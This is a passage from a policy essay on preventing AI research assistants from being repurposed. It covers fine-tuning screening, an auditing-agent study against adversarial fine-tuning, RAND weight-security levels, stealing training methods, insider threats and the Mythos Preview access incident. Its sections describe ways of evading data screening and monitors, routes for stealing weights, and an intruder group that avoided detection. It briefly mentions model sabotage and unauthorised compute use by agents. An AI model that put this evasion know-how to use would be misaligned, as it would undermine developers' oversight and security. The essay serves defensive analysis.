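OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It turned away new customers on 7 May and, on 2 July, customers who had stopped using their tuned models. Nobody will be able to start a fine-tuning job after 6 January. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4.1 means 14 January. OpenAI gives no reason in its timeline. The closure is poor evidence that the company considers fine-tuning dangerous, because weak demand would explain it equally well.

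Microsoft's offer is the most restricted. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that customers must ask their account team for an invitation to tune GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will retire it from its own service on 11 December.

### Vetting the customer

A seller that offers fine-tuning by invitation can ask who the customer is and what the tuned model is for. Microsoft's guide doesn't list its criteria for inviting customers. OpenAI's cut-off dates depend only on whether a customer has used the service before, which doesn't show what the customer plans to do.

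Checking a customer's identity doesn't establish how they will use the model later, whether they want to fine-tune it or only send prompts. But a reviewer has more information about a fine-tuning customer. The customer must submit the training data, and in reinforcement fine-tuning the grader as well, before the model changes. A grader that rewards only mathematics scores is fairly good evidence of what the customer wants.

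### Screening the data

Some companies that sell fine-tuning automatically screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes such a check for GPT-4-era models. The fine-tuning job fails if the check finds too much violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm, but none of these categories concerns AI research.

People can't read every example in the largest fine-tuning datasets. Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples in one dataset for its Gemini 2.5 models. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 14 working years to read them.

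Automatic screening also makes mistakes. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that the company rejected a harmless dataset as unsafe without explaining why. Customers' own accounts show that people find the checks frustrating, but not how often the checks are wrong.

Data that teaches capabilities research is harder to screen, because a line-by-line search for harmful content would find nothing. Suppose two teams each want to fine-tune an assistant with 200 worked examples. One team wants to make small models less sycophantic, and the other wants to make them better at mathematics.

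| Topic of the examples | Alignment team | Capabilities team |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing code that loads data | 50 | 50 |
| Choosing a learning rate | 50 | 50 |
| Removing duplicates from training data | 50 | 50 |
| Interpreting a plot of training error | 40 | 40 |
| Choosing which of two trained models to keep | 10, by sycophancy score | 10, by mathematics score |

The teams could swap 190 of their examples without anyone noticing. The other ten are also harmless, and one alone would be weak evidence of a team's goal, since alignment teams also test mathematics to check that they haven't damaged a model's general abilities. But someone who read all ten together would see which score each team was trying to raise.

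The capabilities team could also leave out those ten examples and name its target later in a prompt. The rest would teach general research skills, and inspecting them could not reveal the team's purpose.

Screening many examples together still helps when each one contains a faint clue. Suppose a screening model flags 6% of a capabilities team's examples and 4% of an alignment team's, and that its errors are independent. In datasets of 10,000 examples, it would flag about 600 and 400, and each total would typically vary by only 20 or so by chance. In datasets of 200, it would flag about 12 and 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. Since a few hundred examples can be enough to tune a model, a customer may never need to submit enough data to reveal the pattern.

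Research on more familiar kinds of misuse has also found item-by-item checks insufficient. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) got past dataset inspection, safety tests and classifiers in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that item-by-item checks have fundamental limits, and called for defences that look across many samples.

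### Testing the tuned model

Microsoft also tests each tuned model before the customer can use it. The test simulates conversations and measures how often the model produces content in the same four harmful categories. The model stays blocked if it does so too often. Such tests can give inconsistent results. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's tests although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same settings had passed.

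*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) combines the data check with the model test. Its auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, query both the original and the tuned model, and run code. It can also run a test of 330 harmful requests, which it adapts to what it found in the data because some tuned models look safe on a standard test and misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. The auditor then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the developer decides how high a score should block release.

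Egler and colleagues tested this on eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the auditor caught the malicious jobs at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
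| Examples and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, both models and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Examples and both models, with ten audits reviewed by a lead agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%, nearly three times that of the standard safety test. Having a lead agent review ten audits also helped a great deal, because single audits of the same job varied and sometimes gave too much weight to a few examples.

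The false-alarm rates are much less certain than they look, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, all on the same five tuned models. A rate of 1% is a single false alarm. Real customers would submit far more varied work. Some of the alarms were also partly justified, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

Even so, these errors are easier to manage than a classifier's errors on ordinary requests. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates above, the auditor would flag about six malicious jobs and ten harmless ones. A person could review all 16, using the data and the auditor's report. The four missed jobs are the bigger worry. Egler and colleagues say attackers could still often evade the auditor. They also expect some attackers to try to mislead it, although the researchers' own attempts to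 distract it failed.

A newer model might catch more, provided its safeguards let it examine the material. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, made it refuse some of that material.

The auditor would probably do worse at detecting repurposing. In these experiments it could confirm a suspicion by getting the tuned model to answer a harmful request, but no single answer about AI research would prove that a model had been repurposed. A developer could instead give the auditor the customer's project description and ask whether the data, the grader and the model's new skills fit it. If a team said it was studying sycophancy but its model suddenly became much better at writing kernels for AI chips, the developer would have good reason to ask questions. A general improvement at running experiments, however, would fit either purpose. Egler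 and colleagues didn't test any fine-tuning jobs of this kind.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Fine-tuning doesn't alter the developer's classifiers, so the developer can still use them to check requests to the tuned model. When OpenAI's monitoring flags possible abuse, OpenAI can hold back the model's answers to that user while it runs more checks, or block the user's access to the model. In November, Google began letting companies that resell its models label each request with an anonymous user identifier, so Google can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

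Monitoring can also reveal evidence that was missing from the training data. If the capabilities team in the example leaves its target out of the data but names it in a prompt, the developer can see the prompt. The difficulties with records of ordinary requests apply here too.

Withdrawing a tuned model is the simplest check to carry out. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to do so sooner for safety reasons. Google or Microsoft could likewise switch off a tuned model hosted on its own servers. Withdrawal stops further use, but the customer keeps any research the model has already done. The customer also keeps the dataset and grader, and could use them to tune another company's model.

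### Refusing, vetting or selling openly

A developer that doesn't offer fine-tuning closes this route to outside users and doesn't need a reliable way to detect misuse. Alignment researchers may lose less than it seems, since the agents in Anthropic's August study trained small open models and nobody had to fine-tune the assistant itself. But some safety research requires tuning a strong model. Egler and colleagues made all 13 of their test models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which will soon stop accepting such jobs.

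Fine-tuning for vetted customers would let that work continue. Google already approves organisations one by one for cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4. For a research assistant, a developer could approve a single project, inspect its data and grader, audit the tuned model and delete it when the project ends. It could also add a review partway through. Microsoft's service already pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when the cost reaches $5,000. The pause is only meant to control spending, and the customer can resume the job with no further limit. These steps would take staff time, and reviewers would still have to judge whether a project was really about alignment.

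Selling fine-tuning to anyone makes most sense for models that customers could tune themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced such a service for models including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and the Chinese Qwen family. Refusing to sell it would inconvenience customers but wouldn't stop anyone who could download the weights and rent processors. The case is less clear for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose weights Google keeps. A tuned version would help a capabilities team only where it beat the newer, well-prompted Gemini 4 models, which is most likely on narrow tasks with a reliable grader.

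Selling fine-tuning access to a developer's strongest research assistant to any customer would be hard to justify at present. The best published auditor misses more than 40% of the attacks it was designed to catch, and capabilities research contains less for it to detect. Vetted access is reasonable when an alignment project needs to change the assistant itself and the developer has the resources to examine the whole fine-tuning job. Most alignment teams could manage with prompts and small open models.

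## Can the weights be kept from thieves?

A thief who copies an assistant's weights escapes the developer's filters, logs and bans, and can fine-tune away the trained refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the design the weights fit into. Many engineers have to know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news stories about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

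### What a thief can do with the copy

An assistant uses much more computing power for AI research than for answering questions. Its agents write and test code for hours, and many of their experiments train another model. The agents in Anthropic's April alignment study cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. A thief who ran a thousand copies day and night at that rate would spend $540,000 a day. Owning the processors would lower the cost, but experiments on larger models would raise it.

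According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times the effective compute that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has in total. Effective compute is processing power adjusted for how efficiently a developer's methods use it. If DeepSeek stole such an assistant, it could still run the assistant, but with fewer copies or smaller experiments.

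A small group could do less with stolen weights than a state or a large company, which could put thousands of copies to work on its next generation of models. A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of ten processors with 200 gigabytes each, which a small group might be able to rent. With one more processor, the group could have the assistant run experiments like those in *PostTrainBench*.

Limits on chips and rented computing power would therefore hold back some thieves even after they had stolen the weights. Transformer describes one proposal before the US Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from using American cloud computing.

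A stolen copy also goes out of date. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the better Opus 5 within months, and anyone who had stolen the older model would have had to steal the new one to keep up. But a thief who wants the assistant for capabilities research can use it to help build a successor, so the copy doesn't have to stay current for long to be useful.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

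Developers keep most of their security plans private, so outsiders can't easily judge how safe the weights are. RAND designed its 2024 framework to give companies and policymakers a common vocabulary. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of reaching and copying the weights. They included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for nonpublic cases.

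The attacks fall into nine categories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the theft of know-how, use the same ones:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software that the developer hasn't updated |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
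| Bypassing the access control system | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | Exploiting a flaw in machine learning software |
| Human intelligence | Bribing staff, or getting a spy hired |
| Access to data or networks | Tapping communications |
| Physical access | Removing storage devices, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment or code that the developer uses |

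RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
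| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop a criminal group but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence service. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND is less confident about the highest level, SL5, than about the lowest. It says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. Some of the measures it recommends against those operations weren't yet feasible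 in 2024.

An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on who attempts it. RAND estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

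A low success rate for each attack can still leave a developer exposed, because the attacker can try several. Suppose five attacks each have a 20% chance of reaching the weights, and their outcomes are independent:

Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The developer's aim is to force the attacker to complete several steps in a row. If an operation needs three independent steps, and the attacker has an 80% chance at each:

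Chance that all three succeed: 0.8³ ≈ 51%

A strong attacker who can get through any one barrier four times in five would fail about half the time against three barriers that fail independently. This is the reason for layered defences, but one stolen administrator account that opens all three would remove the benefit.

### Making the weights hard to copy

RAND's main recommendations begin with keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people authorised to access them. A developer should then harden the interfaces, the software through which staff and programs use the model. Most jobs don't require reading the full weights. An engineer can send prompts or start a training run through an interface that returns the answers or results but has no command for exporting the model.

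Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by keeping them encrypted until they reach a protected part of the hardware. Someone who controls the rest of the machine therefore can't simply read them from memory. RAND also recommends programmes to catch dishonest staff and tests by outside hackers. In 2024 none of the measures on its list was in wide use, though RAND thought companies could adopt them all within a year.

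Hardened interfaces could obstruct alignment researchers who study a model's internals. Shevlane's proposal to run their analysis programs on the developer's servers would help, because the interface could return measurements instead of weights. The developer would have to check that the measurements were not large pieces of the model.

A commercial service is also harder to isolate than an internal tool. RAND notes that customers expect constant online access, which limits how far a developer can cut the model off from other networks. An assistant used only by an in-house alignment team could run on isolated computers with a stored library of papers. Opening it to outside alignment researchers would weaken that isolation.

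Limits on outbound data rely on the weights being large. RAND says those of a leading model can reach terabytes. The time needed to send a model out is its size divided by the connection speed. The last column of this example assumes the thief first compresses the model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which may make it somewhat less capable.

| Outbound speed | Two terabytes | Compressed to half a terabyte |
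|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days |

At 10 megabytes a second, the thief could copy the weights between Friday evening and early Monday. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would stretch the copying to more than seven months, giving the developer more time to notice. The limit helps only if someone is watching, and it has to apply to the whole site's combined traffic. Otherwise, a thief who controlled 100 servers, each limited to 100 kilobytes a second, could still copy at 10 megabytes a second.

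Ordinary traffic can also hide a slow leak. If a service sent out a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, its normal output would be about 4 megabytes a second. The developer can set tighter limits on machines that hold weights but don't serve customers. Network limits don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against thieves who don't work for a state. The standard also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has since reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security,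 reliability and privacy work, and the product teams paused development of most new features.

### How secure the leading developers are

Anthropic's August risk report describes the limits of these defences. It lists ten controls on the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report. Besides outbound limits and two-person approval, the controls include hardware login keys, lists of permitted software, and hourly identity checks on anyone with privileged access to the company's cloud systems. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without indicating which six.

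The protections cover criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other leading developer could yet meet a standard that included those last two groups.

On 4 December, the Financial Times similarly reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

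The press accounts don't name the assessors or describe their method, so the rating is less reliable than a published audit. It is still credible for Anthropic, which had already admitted the same weakness, but there is less outside evidence for OpenAI. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* also points out that the newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic said that more investment was needed and that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security that requires cooperation with government, according to Protothema. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet reports that Anthropic also cited its decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks and its stricter limits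 on the computers it uses for development.

The expense of stronger security partly explains the gap. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports that higher security levels would require cutting systems off from outside networks, tightly controlling global supply chains and restricting staff access. Rosen warned that such measures would slow the companies down and have real economic costs. A company that adopted them alone could fall behind less careful rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

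Some weaknesses lie in buildings and equipment that are hard to change later. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Co-author Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to retrofit with the security they would need.

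For repurposing, the most worrying thieves are the states that can defeat SL3, because they are also the most likely to have large computing clusters and a reason to build more capable AI. SL3 should stop most criminals, who would struggle to pay for a large research effort. It is still worth having, because it is meant to stop industrial spies working for a rival company with its own data centres, and because a criminal who got the weights could sell them or post them online for anyone to use.

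The security level a developer needs may also be rising. RAND's attacker classes date from 2024 and are based mainly on people, money and time. A small group with a strong hacking model might now match attackers in a higher class. In its August risk report, Anthropic expected attackers to improve faster than defences. It also warned that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities by legitimate routes, which makes theft more attractive. A developer that tightens its hosted service should therefore expect to spend more on protecting the weights.

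### What safety frameworks require

Most leading developers have published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such companies. They commit to testing for severe risks and responding with information security, safeguards on deployed models, and accountability measures.

Weight security protects an assistant's research ability from thieves, while deployment safeguards limit what customers can do with it. Weight security seems more important once an assistant can do much of a research team's work, because a thief with a large cluster could then run the equivalent of thousands of such teams. If the assistant only speeds up human engineers, the two are closer in importance, since a rival could get much of the benefit through an ordinary account.

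Anthropic has protected its model weights under ASL-3 and used classifiers for frontier development on Claude Fable 5. When it found it harder to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold, it also committed to publishing reports on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. Those reports concern a model acting against its developer, so they do little to stop a person from repurposing a model.

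Anthropic's voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.0 in February. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it wants every developer to do. The recommendations for the industry include RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), which is at least one level above the reported rating of Anthropic's own security.

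That gap became more serious in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. The announcement was based on expected progress, so there may be some time to improve security before that progress occurs. But RAND's higher security levels can take years of preparation, and the company's training delay lasts weeks.

According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI accepts in section 4.4 of its framework that models it uses only internally may need more security than those it offers to the public. This principle is useful for AI research assistants because a developer's own staff may use its strongest assistant long before customers can. The essay proposes a minimum security standard for internal models, strong enough to defeat OC4 attackers and supported by government expertise and money.

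Most of these commitments leave the companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve of them, found that developers tend to promise future protections instead of specifying them in advance. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several judge their risk relative to competitors, which is especially unhelpful for weight security because if every leading developer is equally exposed to state hackers, none looks worse than the others.

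Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish a general description of their security programme, give a designated agency the details on request and test their own defences regularly. With those details, the agency could compare a company's security with RAND's levels, which the public can't do from a list of controls that omits the caveats.

### Stealing methods instead of a model

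A thief who wants to build better AI may prefer the developer's methods to its assistant. The assistant would be useful immediately, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights. They include model designs, ways of preparing data and training models, and techniques for running a finished model more cheaply.

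Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made each language model they trained afterwards much more useful, though the technique alone would not have given them a usable chatbot.

Better methods also reduce the need for computing power. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend held and a thief obtained two years' worth of a leading developer's improvements, the same result would take about one eighth of the computing power:

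(1/2)^(24 ÷ 8) = 1/8

Stolen methods could therefore ease but not end the chip shortage that would limit a developer's use of a stolen assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how good methods can offset weaker hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, but that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief also needs data and engineers to use a method, although one without them could sell it.

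Limits on outbound data barely affect the theft of training methods and code. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 20-kilobyte description of a training method would take a fifth of a second to send, and a training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, would take about 20 seconds. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing insights, including six specific to know-how, such as reading someone's screen over their shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, deceiving staff and exploiting badly configured systems. A case from October fits their judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers used flaws in other companies' software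 to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging system its staff use for much of their work. The same intrusion would have been of little direct use to someone trying to copy terabytes of weights.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people or computers hold a complete method. The five security levels for insights match the five attacker classes, and each assumes that the weights are also suitably protected. The first two levels mostly require good ordinary security. The third adds formal secrecy classifications and separate networks. The fourth and fifth can require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These levels would probably disrupt research more than equivalent protection for weights, because a company can secure a file without restricting most conversations.

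A developer might aim for security level four for its weights and level two for its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the model. That choice could be a mistake for capabilities research, at least where the likely thief is a state with its own clusters and engineers.

An AI research assistant can spread know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted information to users without permission to see it. Someone who took over an account with access to such an assistant could ask it to find and summarise the company's best training methods. A developer could reduce this risk by giving each assistant only the code that its project needs. The code needed for alignment projects on small open models would seldom include the methods behind the company's next frontier model.

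## Do access controls restrain insiders?

People who work for a developer already have accounts on its internal systems, and many of them need the assistant, the code and the computing clusters to do their jobs. Access controls restrain some insiders much better than others. An employee might copy files and take them to another company. An employee or contractor might do unapproved work on systems they are allowed to use. Or the company's leaders might decide that the alignment assistant should do capabilities research.

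### Employees who steal

In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), a Chinese AI start-up had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. The stolen files described the chips and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

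The Ding case concerned know-how, so tighter protection of model weights wouldn't have prevented it. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that thieves can use stolen AI secrets faster than chip secrets, because someone with a stolen chip design still has to manufacture the chip. Grotto's point applies less to Ding's files, many of which concerned hardware, than it would to a training pipeline.

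The basic defence is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the permissions that their current work requires. Suppose 200 employees can each copy an assistant's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them:

Chance that at least one of 200 is willing: 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Chance that at least one of 20 is willing: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

Cutting the access list to 20 people removes most of the risk, even if no one becomes more honest. Requiring two people to approve each copy reduces it further, because a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. But if approvers grant half of all requests without reading them, the second approval only halves the remaining risk, to about 1%.

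Compartments apply the same idea to projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "information tenting" by 2025. Employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, and staff on the model that became o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection.

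These measures can hinder alignment research. A researcher trying to find out why a model deceives people may need to know how several teams trained it, and compartments are meant to stop anyone from having that overview. The measures also don't prevent every theft. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that a company would need something like a camera on every employee to catch every theft.

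### Training a model without holding its weights

Least privilege is hard to apply to researchers who train models, because they usually write a script and run it on a machine that can read the weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* guesses that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies work this way. Someone with that access could save a copy of the weights and move it out in pieces. They could also run or retrain the model without leaving a log of its answers.

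The company Thinking Machines designed a service called Tinker that avoids giving researchers this access. Most earlier fine-tuning services accept a customer's data and apply a training method that the seller has chosen. Tinker instead offers a few basic operations, which the researcher's own program combines:

1. The program asks Tinker's server to attach a small LoRA adapter to a language model.
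2. It sends examples and a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from what the researcher wants. The server runs the model and calculates how the adapter should change to reduce the loss.
3. The program tells the server to apply the change.
4. It asks the tuned model for sample answers, and the researcher decides what to try next.

The researcher can repeat these steps in almost any order and with almost any loss function, so the service supports most of the common ways to fine-tune a model. They can download the adapter at the end, while the full model stays on the server.

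Tinker works with open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. A developer would gain security by putting its own secret models behind a similar interface. Staff could then invent and test training methods without being able to copy the weights or see the model's architecture, and the server could record every job.

Redwood Research thinks this might cover most research inside AI companies. Many pretraining researchers experiment on small models, and engineers who make models run faster can often use early, weak versions. The main exception is research on a strong model's internals, which includes a good deal of alignment work, so some alignment researchers would keep direct access after most of their colleagues lost it. These are informed guesses about how companies work. Training models through the interface might also be less efficient than running a script directly on the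 weights.

Such an interface would make theft harder, but it wouldn't restrict what researchers train a model to do. An employee could send it mathematics problems instead of examples of honest answers, and the server would train on either. But the developer would have a record of the job, which it might not have if the employee ran a private script.

### Employees who misuse authorised access

An alignment researcher who already runs agents on the company's cluster can repurpose them by writing a different briefing. Least privilege does little to stop this, because the researcher needs the same assistant and much the same tools for the approved work.

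Internal logs are more useful here than logs of customers' requests. An employee usually runs experiments on the developer's cluster, so the developer can record the code, the training data and the results. It can require employees to list an approved project for every job, and reviewers can ask an employee's manager about a job that doesn't fit its project. Employees shouldn't be able to edit the logs that record their work, and someone outside their team should read those logs.

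Reviewers can also monitor the use of computing power. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, by Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), recommends tools that detect AI agents using large amounts of it without permission, for example to start an unauthorised training run. It also suggests limiting how much each experiment can use. The recommendation is mainly about agents acting on their own, but the same monitoring would cover an employee's jobs.

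A meter like this would catch someone trying to train a frontier model in secret, but it would probably miss small experiments. The agents in *PostTrainBench* had one processor for ten hours. At a company with 100,000 processors running all day, that is 10 of the day's 2.4 million processor-hours, or about 0.0004%. To notice such a job, the company would have to look at what it was for.

Helpful-only models, which lack trained refusals, need tighter permissions than ordinary ones. A developer can limit them to named staff working on a particular safety test, set an end date for the access and log every answer. It can also still run its classifiers as filters. These controls matter most for subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. An ordinary internal assistant will already write training code, so someone who wants to repurpose it rarely needs the helpful-only version.

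### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that they gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how a group gained access to the model. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use some of Anthropic's services. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models, which it had learned from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The member who worked for the contractor then let colleagues use the model too.

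Several ordinary controls failed together. The contractor evidently had more access than the job required, and anyone who knew the pattern could predict the model's location. A breach at a supplier had exposed that pattern, and the supplier had been vulnerable through a third party's open-source tool. Even perfect training of Anthropic's own staff might not have prevented this.

The group gained access to the model, but Tom's Hardware doesn't report that they stole its weights, so Anthropic could still end their access by closing the route. The members avoided cybersecurity requests and asked for simple things such as websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

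Someone repurposing a research assistant could hide the same way, because a request to fix training code would look at least as ordinary as a request for a website. Searching the logs for suspicious topics would probably have missed this group. Checking whether each account used only the models it was supposed to use would have been more likely to catch them.

### When the developer repurposes its own assistant

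Developers already use their best assistants for capabilities research. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models speeding up this research were unavailable to the public. Employees with access to the most capable one estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and probably overstates research progress, since Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

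People still direct most of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The managers who choose the goals therefore decide whether the assistant does alignment or capabilities research.

An access control can't bind whoever sets it, because they can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a company reserves an assistant for alignment research. Only alignment staff can log in, two people have to approve any exception, and software records every job. A researcher who wants to use the assistant for something else has to get past all three controls. The chief executive can add the capabilities team to the access list, tell the approvers to agree, or cancel the policy, and the logs would record properly authorised changes.

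Company rules can restrain even powerful insiders when other people have the authority to enforce them. A board could require its own consent before the head of research repurposed the assistant, or give a security team the power to refuse. Public promises also add some pressure. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that visible safety practices help the company recruit staff, and a listed company that misled investors about them would face legal risk. These measures make a policy change slower or riskier, but the company's leaders can still make it.

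Companies are most likely to loosen their own access controls under competition. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A rule like that is weakest when a company is most worried about falling behind, which is also when it has the strongest reason to move an alignment assistant to capabilities research.

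The developer also usually decides whether its own limits have come into force. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic didn't announce that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research until November.

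### Anthropic's 14-day wait

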